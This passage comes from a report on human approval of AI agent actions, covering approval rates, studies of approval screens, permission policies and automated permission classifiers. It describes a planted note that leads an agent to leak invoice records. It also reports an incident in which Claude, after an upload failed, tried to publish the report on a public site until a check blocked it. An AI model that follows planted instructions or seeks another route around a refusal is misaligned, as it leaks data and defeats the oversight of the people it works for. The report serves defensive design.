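They also tested two configurations based on Fides, which completed 36 to 46 per cent of the runs and allowed attacks in 26 to 35 per cent. These results are weak evidence against Fides itself, because the researchers chose the configurations, which had no rules for some of the limits in the tasks, such as exact recipients and actions that may happen only once.

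Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and policies before it chooses a plan. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Prudentia completed more tasks with less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without showing them to the planner. Some tasks still require an exception, and most designs leave a person to decide whether to grant it.

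### How often people approve

People approve nearly everything that programming agents ask to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the 93 per cent approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cited. By August 2026, the rate was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates do not prove that users are careless.

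The August report describes a more revealing experiment, in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic's automated alternative blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison.

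In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed a non-representative sample of 203 developers who use programming agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness and pressure to deliver, so software should not treat it as a sign of trust.

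Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, does not show what the code in that file does.

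### What an approval request must show

An exact description of an agent's next action may still omit the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy individual invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both permitted, and the request does not show what the file contains.

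They recommend that an approval request include:

- the user's original restriction, word for word
- the exact tool, file and recipient, with a new check if any of these change after approval
- the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones, for example that the file contains individual invoice records
- links to the evidence, with any gaps clearly marked

The information should come from a trusted record of tool calls, not from the agent's own description. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the screen on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions:

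| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether reorganising the information helped, because the estimated change in unsafe approvals ranged from a fall of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. When the problem depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two most detailed screens.

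The volunteers also saw correct information every time. In a separate test, the software that supplies the statements detected 89.2 per cent of violations. A reviewer would get no warning about the rest and might trust the screen too much.

### Fewer and better-defined approvals

Silverlock compares constant approval requests to Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people stopped reading the messages. The Cloudflare design allows permitted actions and blocks forbidden ones without asking anyone. A person decides only when someone wants to create or change a task template, or when a permitted action is high-risk. Google's Beyond Zero similarly challenges only requests that need an extra check.

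Users can also approve a plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among the ways to reduce fatigue. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that they do think about them, but their reasons may be technical rather than security-related. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related tool calls into one clearly limited approval that remains valid only while its conditions hold.

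General rules can reduce approval requests without making people safer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

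The general rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. But people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8 per cent of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that judged every action. Overall, the group with general rules blocked about 40 per cent of out-of-task actions, and the other group blocked about 60 per cent. Yan's results do not explain why people with their own rules were more permissive.

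Anthropic now uses a model to make most decisions about whether to allow an action in Claude Code. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user had authorised. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. After the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code refers the decision to a person. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

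### Whether approval may widen a running task

In Silverlock's design, a person can approve only an action that the task's current permissions already include. Each approval covers a fixed resource and scope for a limited time. Nobody can restore a permission that the ratchet has removed. If the reconciliation agent needs to contact the processor after reading the ledgers, someone must authorise a new task in a separate environment. Protected data carried into the new task keeps its restrictions unless an authorised process removes them.

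Kravchenko and colleagues allow an exception during a running task, but only for one exact call. A person, a fixed rule or another model can approve it, within limits the organisation sets in advance. The labels on the data do not change, so the next call needs its own approval. A manager could therefore approve one message to the processor without giving the agent general permission to contact it.

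The exception for a single call is quicker than a new task, but the agent may have written the message after reading a planted instruction. The exception is reasonable when the manager can check the entire message and its recipient. A new task is safer when the agent is trying to send a large file or needs a series of calls, since the manager is unlikely to check every detail.

Approval for a whole session is much riskier because it also covers actions that nobody has seen yet, but it is common. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or selected "don't ask again" for system commands.

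A refusal can also be too narrow. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after someone denies a request. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. If a person refuses to let an agent email a file to an outsider, the system should therefore block every other way of sending that file outside the company.
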